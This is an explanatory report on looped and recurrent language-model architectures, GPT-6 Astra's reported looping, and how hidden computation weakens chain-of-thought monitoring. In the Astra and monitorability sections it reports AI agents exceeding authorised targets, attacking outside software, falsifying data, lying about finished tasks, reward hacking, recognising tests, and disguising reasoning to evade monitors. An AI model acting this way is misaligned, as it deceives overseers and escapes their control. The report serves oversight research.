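In *The Recurrent Transformer*, Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues (2026) trained without such an approximation. In their design, later positions read keys and values computed from a layer's output, rather than from its input as in an ordinary layer. Within one layer, position 3 can then build on the finished result at position 2, which built on position 1. This chain of hidden steps grows with the text, as it does when the top layer feeds the bottom one.

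The design avoids much of the vanishing gradient problem because every position can still read every earlier one directly. Oncescu and colleagues proved a formula for a simplified layer that spreads its attention evenly. If the layer multiplies what it reads by 0.9, the formula implies that about 59% of the error signal from position 100 reaches position 1, compared with about 0.003% in a simple recurrent network with the same factor.

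With 300 million parameters, a 12-layer recurrent model reached a loss of 2.867, and a 6-layer one with wider layers reached 2.860. Ordinary transformers of the same size reached 2.896 and 2.917, and one with 24 layers reached 2.892. The models had equal parameter counts and training data, but not equal training time.

Training time is the main difficulty. The feed-forward block can process only one position of each text at a time, so the team ran 512 texts of 512 tokens together to keep the chip busy. Even then, the chip spent most of its time waiting for instructions. Recording the whole sequence of operations and launching it at once cut the time for one layer from 277 to 82 milliseconds. With 32 texts, the layer still took 39 milliseconds, almost half as long for a sixteenth of the work.

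The batch of 262,144 tokens was already about the largest that models of this size can use efficiently. If each text had 8,192 tokens, the same batch would hold only 32 texts, and most of the chip would be idle. Oncescu and colleagues also reorganised the attention calculation so that it moves much less data, but this does not help the feed-forward block.

### Guessing all the states and correcting them

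Another approach computes an exact nonlinear recurrence in parallel. *Parallelizing non-linear sequential models over the sequence length* (Lim, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes a version called DEER, which guesses every state at once, then corrects all the guesses together until they stop changing.

Suppose the rule is to square the current number, divide by 10 and add the next entry in a list. If the starting number is 2 and the entries are 1, 2, 1 and 3, the correct states are 1.400, 2.196, 1.482 and 3.220.

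DEER might start with a guess of 2 for every state. Near 2, the curve *h*²/10 is close to the straight line 0.4*h* − 0.4, so the program replaces *h*²/10 with that line. This makes the rule linear, so a parallel scan can compute all the states together, giving 1.400, 2.160, 1.464 and 3.186. The program then uses these better guesses to find new lines that approximate the curve, and repeats the scan. The second round gives 1.400, 2.196, 1.482 and 3.220, which are correct to three decimal places.

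The backward pass is easier, because the rule for error signals is already linear and needs only one scan.

Lim and colleagues ran a small recurrent network up to about 1,000 times as fast as the usual sequential method, and training was more than 10 times as fast. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) reports a speedup of up to 20 times for an untrained network. Once the chip was fully occupied, running time grew in proportion to sequence length.

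Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, used the method at Apple to train language models with 7 billion parameters. Their code ran up to 665 times as fast as a simple sequential version, and three rounds of correction were always enough. Their versions of the LSTM and the similar GRU reached perplexities (another measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 9.16 and 9.19. A transformer scored 9.55, but it lacked components that the recurrent models borrowed from Mamba. Mamba-2, whose recurrence is linear, did best with 8.62.

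The nonlinear networks did better on artificial tasks. A single nonlinear layer learned to tell whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones, while Mamba-2 and the transformer did no better than chance. This ability came from nonlinear recurrence, but it did not make the networks better at predicting ordinary text.

### When the corrections fail

For each position, DEER needs a matrix describing how every number in one state affects every number in the next. With states of 4,096 numbers, each matrix takes about 34 MB at 16 bits per entry. A single text of 8,192 tokens would need about 275 GB, more than three times the memory of an 80 GB chip. In ParaRNN, Danieli and colleagues avoided this by letting each number in the state depend only on its own previous value and leaving later feed-forward blocks to mix the numbers. A model that feeds its top layer back to the bottom would lose most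 of the benefit of that feedback if it used this simplification. Such a model also reads all earlier positions through attention, whereas ParaRNN assumes that each state depends only on the previous one.

The method can also need too many rounds. Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, showed that this depends on whether small disturbances to the state grow or fade. They measure it with the Lyapunov exponent:

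λ = (1/*T*) × log of the size of (*J*_T × … × *J*₁), for very large *T*

Here *J*ₜ describes how strongly the state at step *t* depends on the one before. If λ is negative, disturbances fade, and the time needed grows at worst with the square of log *T*. If λ is positive, disturbances grow, and the corrections converge too slowly to be useful. The twelve-number list from the start of this account behaves like the positive case, since a small early mistake can change every later result.

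This limits how much the method can help hidden reasoning. Bengio and colleagues showed in 1994 that when disturbances fade, error signals fade too. And a calculation that parallel hardware can finish in time proportional to (log *T*)² is not inherently serial. The method therefore works best on recurrences that add little serial depth, and seems to fail on the long serial calculations for which neuralese would be most useful.

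The repeated passes in the Latent Recurrent Transformer are a simpler form of guessing and correcting. They copy the latest state from the neighbouring position without estimating how errors spread, so they need no large matrices. Lim and colleagues point out that such methods converge more slowly and may not converge at all. Huang and colleagues simply stop after a few passes.

### Scale and the four historical factors

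| Design | Added or pretrained | Largest model tested | Hidden transfers covered in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Added | 14 billion | All, one after another |
| Hybrid agents | Added | 14 billion | One |
| Latent Recurrent Transformer | Pretrained | 2.1 billion | Two to four |
| Recurrent Transformer | Pretrained | 300 million | Whole text of 512 tokens |
| ParaRNN | Pretrained | 7 billion | Whole text, separately for each number in the state |

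ParaRNN's largest training runs took roughly 5.5 × 10²¹ operations, assuming the usual 20 training tokens per parameter. That is about 1/9,000 of the operations used to train the largest language model known when Epoch AI estimated the latency limit.

Designs that feed an upper layer's output back to lower layers train well in parallel only when they approximate the recurrence over a few tokens. Unlike exact recurrence, these approximations also suit existing chips, because each pass is an ordinary transformer pass.

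Instability has been less of a problem than the history of recurrent networks would suggest, but it would be most likely on long chains, and few of these models trained on them. The software is also immature. Zou and colleagues had to extend existing programs to serve their agents, and Oncescu and colleagues had not yet written specialised GPU code. Developers have solved such problems before when the gain was large, as with mixture of experts. At equal training compute, the gain from pretraining with recurrence has so far been small, and none of these experiments tested whether it grows when a model learns to use hundreds of hidden steps in a row on hard problems.

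## A deployed case: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to press reports, it loops some of its layers. It is also harder to monitor through its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers disagree about whether looping explains this difference, and OpenAI has published too little for outsiders to settle the question.

### Who said what

On 1 September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, or looping. According to Hashim, the claim came from an anonymous person "with knowledge of Astra's development". The report compared the technique to the one in Huginn, the research model with 32 loops, but said OpenAI had limited it to keep the chain of thought readable.

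A few hours later Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on social media that the depth of the company's current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He said he wanted to stop confused reporting from setting off a race towards models that nobody can monitor. He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, and when Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to his post. According to Fortune (2026), Pachocki and several colleagues said that OpenAI had limited its use of the looped architecture, which implies that it does use some looping.

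OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discloses less. Its training section covers data filtering and reinforcement learning but not layers or loops. In the section on monitorability, OpenAI writes that changes in the model's control over its chain of thought are "not differentially due to any architectural changes". This wording doesn't confirm or describe an architectural change. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to report such changes.

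The public evidence for looping therefore comes from one anonymous source and from replies that disputed how much looping matters but not whether Astra does it. This is fairly good evidence that Astra loops some layers, but it doesn't show how many it loops or how many times.

### What "within a factor of two" allows

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, Astra could perform anything from 50 to 200 layer computations per token. It could reach 200 by running 100 layers twice or 50 layers four times. With 50 layers, it could also reach 200 by running 40 of them once and the other ten 16 times.

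The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra uses three or four loops, assuming it has somewhat fewer layers than GPT-4 but at least half as many. The guess is reasonable if the whole stack loops, but if only a few layers do, as in Huginn, the number of loops could be much higher.

For oversight, total depth matters more than the number of loops. The essay suggests that a looped model may be slightly easier to monitor than an ordinary one of equal depth, because reusing weights restricts what the model can compute.

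It also matters whether Pachocki was counting the depth of the whole computation or the layers per token. If Astra's loops share storage for past hidden states, its full chain of hidden steps could grow with the length of the answer. Taken literally, a limit on total depth would rule this out, but a limit on layers per token would not.

Researchers also disagree about how much serial depth is too much. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that a model reasons mainly in text if no chain of more than 100,000 serial operations bypasses readable tokens. By his count, one forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400, so a model could make 250 such passes between tokens and still qualify. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, thinks this limit is far too generous. Experts in circuit complexity have told him that a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low, and he calls a limit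 in the hundreds a "fake bound". Astra is far below Roger's threshold, but by Irving's standard even some ordinary transformers may be too deep.

### How Astra compares with GPT-5.6 Sol

In OpenAI's monitorability tests, one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. For example, the monitor might have to judge whether a hint influenced the first model's answer, or whether that model cheated on a coding task. Monitors score higher both for catching real cases and for clearing innocent ones.

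Monitors that read the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, whether or not they also saw the actions. Monitors that saw only the actions did better on Astra, although OpenAI attributes part of that improvement to flaws in the tests.

Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter and more often empty, and in several tests the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared texts of equal length. The gap remained in a test of destructive actions and in a health test involving a patient's opinion. There, something in the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but Astra wrote a plausible justification in its reasoning that didn't mention it.

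The table adds figures from two outside testers, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the evaluation lab Apollo Research.

| Measure | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed an instruction about its chain of thought (750 to 1,250 tokens) | OpenAI | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeyed such an instruction in a separate test | UK AISI | 48% | 93% |
| Length of mathematics problem solved without a chain of thought | UK AISI | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
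| Coding tasks flagged for serious misbehaviour | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Coding tasks flagged for minor misbehaviour | OpenAI | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Coding tasks where the reasoning mentioned a possible test | OpenAI | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |

The first two rows measure how well a model can control its own chain of thought. OpenAI asked the models to solve a problem while following a rule about the reasoning text, such as using only lowercase letters. The widely repeated rise from 16.1% to 60.9% applies only to reasoning texts of about a thousand tokens. OpenAI compared texts of similar length because short ones are easier to control and Astra writes less. An overseer has less reason to assume that the reasoning text is candid if the model can shape it on request, though this ability doesn't necessarily mean the model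 is hiding anything.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, it evaded some monitors more often than Sol did, but OpenAI found no sign that it could disguise long reasoning as unrelated text. UK AISI could generally follow Astra's raw reasoning, though it was more compressed than Sol's and contained more phrases with no clear meaning.

Astra had better alignment scores than Sol. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. OpenAI also reports that in a test based on the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of runs and Astra in none. But in a related simulation by UK AISI, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention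 internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out.

Apollo Research thinks its own low figure is weak evidence about Astra's alignment, because the testing period was short and Astra's reasoning so often mentioned that it might be in a test. The alignment scores also depend partly on monitorability, because OpenAI's standard monitor reads the chain of thought along with the actions. A model that writes less reasoning may therefore receive fewer flags for the same conduct. This probably affects minor flags, such as those for overstated confidence, more than serious ones, such as those for deleting data without permission, which the monitor can see in the actions.

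### Did looping cause the decline?

Tomek Korbak, who worked on monitorability at OpenAI, said the company believed that the decline came from a jump in intelligence, not from architecture or direct training on the chain of thought. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay published three days after the release, gave three causes, none of them architectural. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise. They have become better at manipulating their own reasoning. And better pretraining has made them much more capable without written reasoning.

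OpenAI's best evidence is that Astra's control over its chain of thought rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. If the architecture stayed the same during that stage, looping alone can't explain the rise. Looping could still have contributed if a model that can do more in its hidden states also learns more easily to separate its reasoning from what it writes.

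OpenAI's denial in the system card also covers only control over the chain of thought, not what Astra can solve without one, where looping should have the most direct effect. OpenAI reports that the two abilities rose together. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that some architectural changes do improve reasoning without a chain of thought.

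UK AISI's figures imply that the problems Astra can solve without writing are 8.6 times as long as Sol's. The essay on Astra's architecture cites experiments with open-weight models in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled that length. By this rough rule, a depth 2.3 times Sol's would be enough to explain the whole increase. Pachocki's statement allows for such a difference, because he compared Astra with GPT-4, not Sol. If Sol had half as many layers as GPT-4 and Astra had twice as many, Astra would have four times as many as Sol.

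The published numbers are consistent with either a large or a negligible effect of depth, so the calculation doesn't show that depth was the cause. The essay gives the figure of 1.3 with little confidence and says repeated layers probably help less than new ones. UK AISI also warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

Comparing Astra with Sol cannot narrow this down, because the models differ in too many ways. OpenAI changed the pretraining data, the grading in reinforcement learning and the safety training, and it may have changed the model's size. Astra is also far more capable on some tests. Raschka notes that it scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, while Sol scored 7.8%. Any of these differences could reduce how much a model needs to write, and the comparison shows only their combined effect.

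Intelligence and looping are compatible explanations. Developers loop layers to make a model more capable for its size. If looping made Astra more capable, and more capable models write less, Korbak and the critics could both be right. Comparing Astra with an unlooped model of equal ability would leave out this part of looping's effect.

Some critics argue that the decline is too large for the trend in capability to explain. Even if they are right, the unexplained part could come from looping, new forms of reinforcement learning, or training data about how laboratories monitor their models.

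A useful experiment would be to train two models on the same data, one with loops and one without, and then give both the same reinforcement learning. It would take less compute to run Astra itself with fewer loops and measure which problems it can still solve without writing out its reasoning, although a looped model may do badly with a number of loops it wasn't trained with. Only OpenAI can run these tests. It also has no plans to offer the mode in which Astra answers without reasoning, so outsiders can't easily repeat UK AISI's measurement either.

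### The critics and the replies

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote after the first report that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He already thought the amount of hidden reasoning in Astra was probably limited. His main worry was that the natural next step is to increase it until models reason almost entirely in hidden states. He had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident and said the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought.

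Pachocki's reply did not remove this worry. Greenblatt pointed out that Astra might have a "dial" that OpenAI had set low but could easily turn up. To deepen an ordinary transformer, a company has to add layers and train them. With a looped model, it might only need to raise the number of loops and train a little more.

Experiments on smaller models suggest that developers can adjust the number of loops after training only if they prepare the model for it during training. Ouro got worse beyond the four loops used in its training, whereas Huginn, which was trained with a varying number, could use up to 64. OpenAI has not said whether it trained Astra with a fixed or varying number of loops, and knowing this would be more informative than knowing the model's current depth.

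Greenblatt also asked whether the design makes it natural to add many more loops in a later model. In controlled experiments so far, two loops usually gave the best return on compute, which is mildly reassuring, but those experiments used far less compute than a model like Astra.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, reacted with alarm to the first report and then thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low. He still saw the start of a race to the bottom, in which other companies might go further even if OpenAI stopped, and he urged Pachocki to help set an industry-wide standard. This argument depends only on deeper looping being useful and companies competing, not on whether looping has already harmed Astra's monitorability.

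The strongest point in Pachocki's favour is that depth has changed little since GPT-4 in 2023. A model at most twice as deep still has to work through long problems in writing, and a company could have reached the same depth by stacking more ordinary layers, which would hardly have caused alarm. He also had good reason to object to the reporting, because competitors who wrongly believe that OpenAI has given up on readable reasoning have less reason to preserve it themselves. If he is right about the causes, avoiding looped designs would not stop the decline.

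Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, argued that the chain of thought was always too fragile to serve as a backstop for long-term safety, and that a strategy that depends on keeping it readable will eventually fail. He thinks work on making models understandable should go far beyond the chain of thought. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that the fact that a tool will eventually fail is no reason to break it while it is useful and has no long-term replacement.

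Achiam makes a good case for developing other methods, and OpenAI says it is investigating some, including monitors that read a model's hidden states. Shavit has the better argument about the present, because OpenAI still relies on the chain of thought to study how its models behave. Pachocki calls it the company's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment training works.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and other developers

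OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some of them. None of the main findings concerns the number of layers or loops. The further decline in monitorability would support Korbak's view that training and capability are responsible if OpenAI kept the architecture unchanged, but it would fit the critics' view equally well if OpenAI added loops.

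Anthropic has not confirmed that it uses looping. Tech Newsday's *Open-source project proposes loop-based architecture for Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* describes outsiders' guess at the model's design, which is not evidence of what Anthropic built. The public evidence on whether Google's Gemini models use looping seems to be no better.

Open-weight models give firmer evidence because anyone can inspect them. They include GLM-5.4, Inkling 2 Mini and Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs its 22 layers twice. Nanbeige's developers pretrained it on 28 trillion tokens, far more than most looping experiments have used. They found two passes the best compromise because more passes hardly improved the model and made training much slower. Looping has therefore spread beyond one company, but with low loop counts.

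### What Astra shows about cost

If The Information's report is correct, OpenAI used looping in its main model, Astra, despite the cost. This fits the view that designs spread when they keep training parallel, but it doesn't show that looping made Astra cheaper to train. In the controlled experiments, looping saved memory but not training compute in dense models, and it saved some compute in mixture-of-experts models. OpenAI has not said whether it wanted to save memory or compute.

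The essay on Astra's architecture raises the possibility that reinforcement learning now takes enough of the compute to make recurrent models worthwhile. That argument applies to designs that give up parallel training. Looping doesn't require giving it up, so Astra is not evidence that token-to-token recurrence has become practical.

It is also unclear why OpenAI stopped at this depth. The Information and Fortune both reported that the company limited the depth to keep the reasoning readable. If more loops would have made Astra better, only that decision keeps its depth low, and a competitor could decide otherwise. But the smaller experiments suggest that more loops would have helped too little to justify the extra computation, in which case other companies have little reason to go deeper for now.

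## Measurements of how hidden computation affects oversight

Text-based oversight is weakening even without a change of architecture, because better pretraining lets models solve longer problems before they write anything. Looping can weaken it further, and token-to-token recurrence could weaken it much more. Researchers estimate these effects by calculating how much hidden computation a design allows, testing what models can solve without writing out their reasoning, and checking how often monitors catch misbehaviour.

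### Why models write their reasoning down

Korbak and colleagues argue that models write out their reasoning partly because they need to and partly from habit. Many of the most severe risks probably require a model to write out its reasoning, because copying its own weights out of a laboratory or sabotaging research without getting caught would take planning. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the worst harms generally require this much reasoning, and they expect some dangerous actions to require very little as people trust models with more important work. Even on a hard task, a model could write out only the harmless part of its reasoning.

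Models' written reasoning has already helped overseers. Models that cheat in training often write phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning, and models that only pretend to share their developers' goals often reveal this there too. Nobody knows how much of this happens because models need to write out their reasoning and how much is habit. The difference matters because a model that writes out of habit may stop when it learns that someone reads its reasoning, whereas the need remains as long as the architecture imposes it.

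The two kinds of recurrence affect need and habit differently:

| Design | Need to write | Habit of writing |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four loops | Remains for long tasks | Can remain |
| Dozens of loops | Remains only for much longer tasks | Can remain |
| Token-to-token recurrence alongside text | Gone | Can remain, and is all that oversight has left |
| Hidden steps in place of text | Gone | Gone for those steps |

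Korbak and colleagues advise developers to build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and use them when deciding whether to train or release a model. A developer might decide against an architecture whose reasoning nobody can monitor, or return to an earlier version of a model if monitorability falls during training. They also allow that a small loss of monitorability could be worth it if directly supervising the reasoning made a model much better aligned.

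They make no recommendation on showing the raw reasoning to users. Users could report problems, but the publicity might push developers to train the reasoning to look safe, which would make it less informative.

### Whether hard tasks bring reasoning into the open

In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether models can hide reasoning that a task requires. They gave a model a hard question in biology, chemistry or physics and told it to disguise its reasoning as work on one of the other two subjects. A second model then estimated how likely the text was to contain reasoning about the real subject. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that neither Gemini 2.0 Flash nor Gemini 2.5 Pro could fool this monitor unaided. METR repeated the work with models from other companies and found that Claude and GPT models also struggled to evade monitors.

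Earlier studies found that a model's chain of thought often leaves out what influenced its answer. These studies typically put a hint in a multiple-choice question and checked whether the model mentioned using it. Copying a hint takes almost no reasoning, so the model doesn't need to mention it. Emmons and colleagues found that the chain of thought is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task, which explains much of the disagreement between studies.

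In OpenAI tests from late 2025, reported in *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues gave models tasks that they could not complete because the tools failed or key information was missing, then checked whether the models lied about having finished. Lying about this takes no planning, and some models did it without any trace in their reasoning. In the other tests of misbehaviour, the researchers looked for misbehaviour that monitoring had missed and found only cases where the correct label was doubtful.

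These results support the argument from necessity for the transformers of 2025, but they depend on how poorly those models controlled their own text. A model that can disguise long reasoning on request would evade the same monitor even if it still had to write that reasoning out, so researchers would have to repeat the tests on each new generation of models. A model with token-to-token recurrence could write about chemistry while it solved the physics problem in its hidden states.

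### Calculating opaque serial depth

Redwood Research's rule of thumb for opaque serial depth gives about 80 steps per layer for a model with 4,096 values per hidden state and a text of 32,768 tokens. The table applies this figure to several real models and a hypothetical one. It treats all the models as equally wide so that only the arrangement of layers differs, and it assumes that loops don't share storage for past hidden states. The layer count for Ouro, which runs 48 layers four times, comes from Raschka.

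| Model | Layer computations between tokens | Approximate opaque depth |
|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B, 22 layers run twice | 44 | 3,520 |
| Qwen3-235B, no loops | 94 | 7,520 |
| GLM-5.4, 28 of 78 layers run twice | 106 | 8,480 |
| Huginn, 4 of 8 layers run 32 times | 132 | 10,560 |
| Ouro 2.6B, 48 layers run 4 times | 192 | 15,360 |
| 94 layers with 1,000 hidden steps | 94,000 | 7,520,000 |

Halving the width would lower each figure by about 5%, so the comparison doesn't depend much on that simplification. The number of loops alone is a poor guide to depth. Nanbeige loops but has less than half the depth of Qwen3, and Huginn, even with 32 loops, has a depth below 11,662, the highest published bound for Google's unlooped Gemma 3 models. Passing a hidden state along for 1,000 steps raises the depth to several hundred times that of any other model in the table.

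Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to let outside evaluators verify the depth of their models, including unreleased prototypes. A company could report depth as a multiple of some open model's depth, calculated in the same way. This ratio would reveal little about the design, and a company that used a rearrangement to get a lower number would have to apply it to the open model too. The evaluators might not need to see the architecture, because they could interview employees and give those employees a way to report false statements.

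Depth does not capture one kind of hidden reasoning. Several agents could pass each other parts of their stored keys and values instead of written messages. Redwood Research points out that this could allow a great deal of unreadable communication while barely raising the depth of the whole system.

Depth also doesn't show whether a model has learned to use the steps it has. Redwood Research therefore suggests measuring capability without written reasoning (no-CoT capability) as well, and comparing it with overall capability. Suppose that in past models, every 10-point rise in the general capability score came with a 6-point rise in the no-CoT score. If a new architecture raises the general score by 10 and the no-CoT score by 15, the extra 9 points suggest that the design favours hidden reasoning. This comparison could help show whether Astra is less monitorable because of a jump in intelligence,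 as OpenAI says, or because of looping, as the critics say.

### Scoring what a monitor can detect

Guan and colleagues measure monitorability directly. They define it as how accurately a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour, so it depends on the monitor as well as the model. A faithful chain of thought in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French. Their main score is:

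g-mean² = share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that guesses at random has a g-mean² of 0.25. More familiar scores, such as F1, change with how often a model misbehaves. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad runs and clears 95% of good ones. Its g-mean², the product of those two rates, is 0.855 however often the model misbehaves. Its F1 score is 0.92 if half of 1,000 runs are bad, but 0.41 if only 20 are. Judged by F1, a better-behaved model would therefore look harder to monitor even if nothing about its reasoning had changed.

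The suite of tests establishes what really happened in three ways. In some tests, the outcome alone shows this. If a coding task is impossible and the model's program passes every check, the model must have cheated. In others, experts list every known route to the solution of a mathematics or physics problem, and the monitor must find one of those routes in the reasoning behind a correct answer. For a problem that asks for the speed of a muon that travels 1,000 metres in its lifetime, the experts found three routes, each relying on a named result from relativity.

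The remaining tests change something in the prompt and check whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer. Suppose a model picks option D 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time when a hint points to D. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or about 71% of the D answers given with the hint. A monitor that attributes at least 71% of those answers to the hint gets the maximum score for detecting the hint's influence.

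This rule is lenient. If the model followed the hint 80% of the time and guessed the rest of the time, the hint caused 94% of the D answers, and a monitor could miss a quarter of those and still get full marks. Guan and colleagues therefore recommend tests in which the behaviour is rare without the hint. Random variation is another problem when the hint has little effect. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released a new way to filter out such cases, along with most of the datasets, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

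### Longer reasoning and larger models

Models that wrote more were generally easier to monitor. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did far better than one that saw only the actions and final answers, and a monitor that saw everything usually did best. The monitor without the chain of thought scored low, and Guan and colleagues treat its score as a baseline for how well monitoring would work if models reasoned in neuralese.

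Even this baseline may be too optimistic, because the models in these tests planned in readable text. Redwood Research notes that an agent whose reasoning is hidden could plan less conspicuous actions, so its actions might reveal less than those of today's models.

Larger models were less monitorable, probably because they can do more in one forward pass and so write less of their work down. A developer could often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, and get nearly the same performance with better monitorability. Guan and colleagues call the extra compute this takes a monitorability tax.

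The same tradeoff applies to looping. Running a model's whole stack of layers twice for each token takes about as much computation as letting the unlooped model write twice as many tokens. Only the extra tokens give the monitor more to read. If both methods improve the model equally, an overseer should prefer the extra tokens, although users may have to wait longer for an answer.

A weak monitor also improved when it had more time to think, and it improved faster if it could read the chain of thought. In many of the tests, it helped to ask the model follow-up questions and read its reasoning about them. Overseers could still ask a model that reasons in hidden states such questions, but they would have only its later account, without a record of its reasoning from the time.

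All the suite's monitors were OpenAI models, which may read the reasoning of other OpenAI models more easily, and most of its tests don't train the model to hide anything. Redwood Research proposes harder tests, in which a model must complete a secret side task while a monitor reads its reasoning. The testers would first simply ask the model to avoid detection, then optimise the prompt, and finally train the model to evade the monitor. If the model still fails to hide its reasoning after this training, that is much stronger evidence that it can't than if it had never tried.

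### Reinforcement learning and control over the text

In 2025 reinforcement learning seemed to do little harm to monitorability. Guan and colleagues followed two large OpenAI training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability rose at the start of both and then held roughly steady, apart from a clear dip midway through the Codex Max run. These changes mostly matched changes in how much the models wrote. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) likewise describes monitorability as something that can arise spontaneously when models train on tasks with checkable answers.

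To check its tests, the team also rewarded a model for making its reasoning unhelpful to a monitor, and the tests detected the change. The model's chain of thought became drastically shorter, and later in training it was sometimes a single filler word such as "Weasel". Another model, which the team penalised only for mentioning three specific topics, got worse on just one of 13 evaluations. A narrow mistake in training may therefore do limited damage, but a developer using a narrow set of tests could miss it.

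In March 2026 OpenAI reported that reasoning models have little control over their chains of thought, another encouraging result for oversight. It gave 13 models rules about their chains of thought, and the frontier models followed them between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Their reasoning often included a statement that they were breaking the rule, but they continued anyway. Larger models had more control, and further post-training reduced it.

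By the autumn this had changed, with Astra gaining more control over its chain of thought during reinforcement learning. In November, OpenAI published a study of how each part of a model's development affects monitorability. It measured this indirectly through no-CoT capability, which reflects how much a model needs to write, and controllability, which reflects how easily it could override the habit of writing candidly.

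| Part of development | Measure affected | Direction found |
|---|---|---|
| Better pretraining (lower perplexity) | No-CoT capability | Rises |
| Some architectural changes | No-CoT capability | Rises |
| Reinforcement learning | Controllability | Can rise |
| Training on model-generated data | Controllability | Can rise |

OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. Eleven months earlier, Guan and colleagues had seen no particular reason to worry about the trends they measured. The two studies measured different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and one that can disguise its reasoning on request may never do so unprompted. But both proxies measure what a model could do if it had a reason to hide something,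 which is the case that matters most for safety.

Evidence from outside the company supports this. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports on the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of frontier models. Many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

### Perplexity and what models can do without writing

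Perplexity restates a model's average prediction penalty as a number of choices:

perplexity = e^(average penalty per token)

A language model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Companies have tried to lower perplexity for as long as they have built these models.

Lower perplexity correlates with more hidden reasoning because much human text leaves out the thinking behind it. A document may state that 37 × 43 = 1,591 without showing any working. To predict the digits well, a model has to do the multiplication inside its forward passes, so pretraining rewards hidden computation of this kind.

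*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 2026) presents evidence that a base model's perplexity strongly predicts what its finished versions can do without written reasoning. It also argues that architectural changes such as looping can raise this ability further.

Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that, without visible reasoning, an internal OpenAI model can do tasks that take a person about 25 minutes, with a plausible range of 15 to 50 minutes. If the trend holds, models will manage hour-long tasks in 2027. The post also includes a check of the relationship in 25 open-weight models.

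According to the summary, Astra's score without reasoning on one benchmark was about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend for earlier models, and GPT-6.2 Astra's score on another was about 8 above. Astra looks normal on OpenAI's own trend line because that line includes Astra. If these second-hand figures are right, better pretraining doesn't fully explain Astra's no-CoT capability, but the figures don't show whether looping explains the rest. A trend fitted to a few earlier models can also have so little scatter that even a modest departure from it is many standard deviations.

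The link between perplexity and no-CoT capability is only a correlation, and larger models trained on more data improve on both. This hardly matters for oversight, since companies will keep making such models. A ban on recurrence would slow the growth of hidden reasoning but not stop it. Much of the written reasoning that monitors read today comes from tasks that later transformers will be able to do without writing out their reasoning.

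### Training models to write more informatively

Developers may be able to strengthen the habit of writing. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information:

information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning

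If a model answers yes and no equally often, its answer carries 1 bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning lets a reader predict the answer correctly 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning supplied 0.53 bits. The method needs no labels, and because it doesn't use a monitor, it avoids teaching the model to fool a particular one.

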